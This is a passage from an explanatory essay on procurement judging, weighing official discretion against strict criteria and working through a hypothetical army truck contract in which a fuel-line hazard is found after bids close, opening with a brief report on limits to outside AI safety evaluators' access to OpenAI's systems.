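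The evaluators' access has limits too. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

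### Discretion against strict rules

If a strict list omits a hazard, it will be left out of the judging in every contest until someone revises the list. An official with discretion can act on a dangerous fault that nobody listed, but can also exaggerate or invent one, so the case for discretion depends partly on how often each happens.

Suppose that in 100 contests, five leading designs have a serious hazard that the criteria miss. Officials with full discretion catch four of them. They also raise a false or exaggerated alarm in 4 per cent of the other 95 contests, or nearly four, so only about half of their late objections are genuine. Under a strict rule, officials would avoid the unfair rejections but approve all five dangerous designs.

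Independent confirmation could reduce both problems. If testers from outside the programme confirm 90 per cent of the genuine objections and 10 per cent of the false ones, about nine in ten confirmed objections are genuine, and the buyer still catches 3.6 of the five dangerous designs on average. The testers need to be independent, because if they answer to the official who raised the alarm, they may confirm most of the false objections as well.

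The balance also depends on how much harm each mistake does. An unfair rejection may be justified to avoid a fault that kills crews, but not to avoid one that merely annoys them. If bidders come to expect unfair rejections, some will stop competing, and the buyer will have fewer designs to choose from. The buyer therefore has good reason to allow discretion only for severe hazards and to keep strict rules for everything else.

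### A severe hazard after bids close

Suppose the army buying trucks discovers only after bids close that truck A's fuel line rubs. By then, A leads on the announced criteria, at $400 million against $430 million for truck B. The solicitation has no criterion for fire, but it lets the army disqualify a design for a potentially fatal hazard if outside testers confirm the hazard and the company can't correct it.

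The army could disqualify A immediately, but that would cost an extra $30 million and would be a harsh response to a fault that a clip and a longer hose might fix. A's maker would probably protest, and GAO took just over three months to decide Glock's protest. Disqualification makes more sense if the company fails to fix the fault.

Amending the solicitation is fairer. The army could add a gate requiring that no part of the fuel system wear through during a set number of hours on a vibrating rig, and let both companies revise their proposals. Few other manufacturers would have stayed out because of this requirement, so the army probably wouldn't have to restart the competition. It would need to word the gate carefully, because a requirement about one particular hose could reveal A's design to its rival.

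The army should then retest both trucks. However, a test designed around A's fault would probably miss an equally dangerous fault in B's brakes. Engineers should spend the same number of hours searching each truck for fatal hazards, preferably without knowing which one is ahead. The extra work delays the new trucks, so crews have to keep using the old ones, which may be dangerous too.

The remaining option is to give A the contract and require a fix. This keeps the lower price, but the fix may fail or cause a new problem, as the pistol's lighter trigger parts may have done. Let q be the chance that the corrected truck passes, K the cost of keeping B's offer open until the retest, and L the extra cost of a new competition compared with switching to B. Letting B go immediately is cheaper only if

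(1 − q) × L < K

If L is $60 million and K is $6 million, q has to be above 90 per cent. Engineers who have just discovered the fault may not be that sure. If they aren't, the army should hold B's offer open and sign with A only after the corrected truck passes.

A sensible compromise is therefore to amend the solicitation, search and retest both trucks, allow time for repairs, and disqualify a truck only if it still fails. The army would then use the original criteria and weights to choose between the trucks that passed. An official who favours B could abuse this procedure by ordering a search only when A is ahead. The army can prevent that by scheduling the same search in every contest, before anyone adds up the scores.
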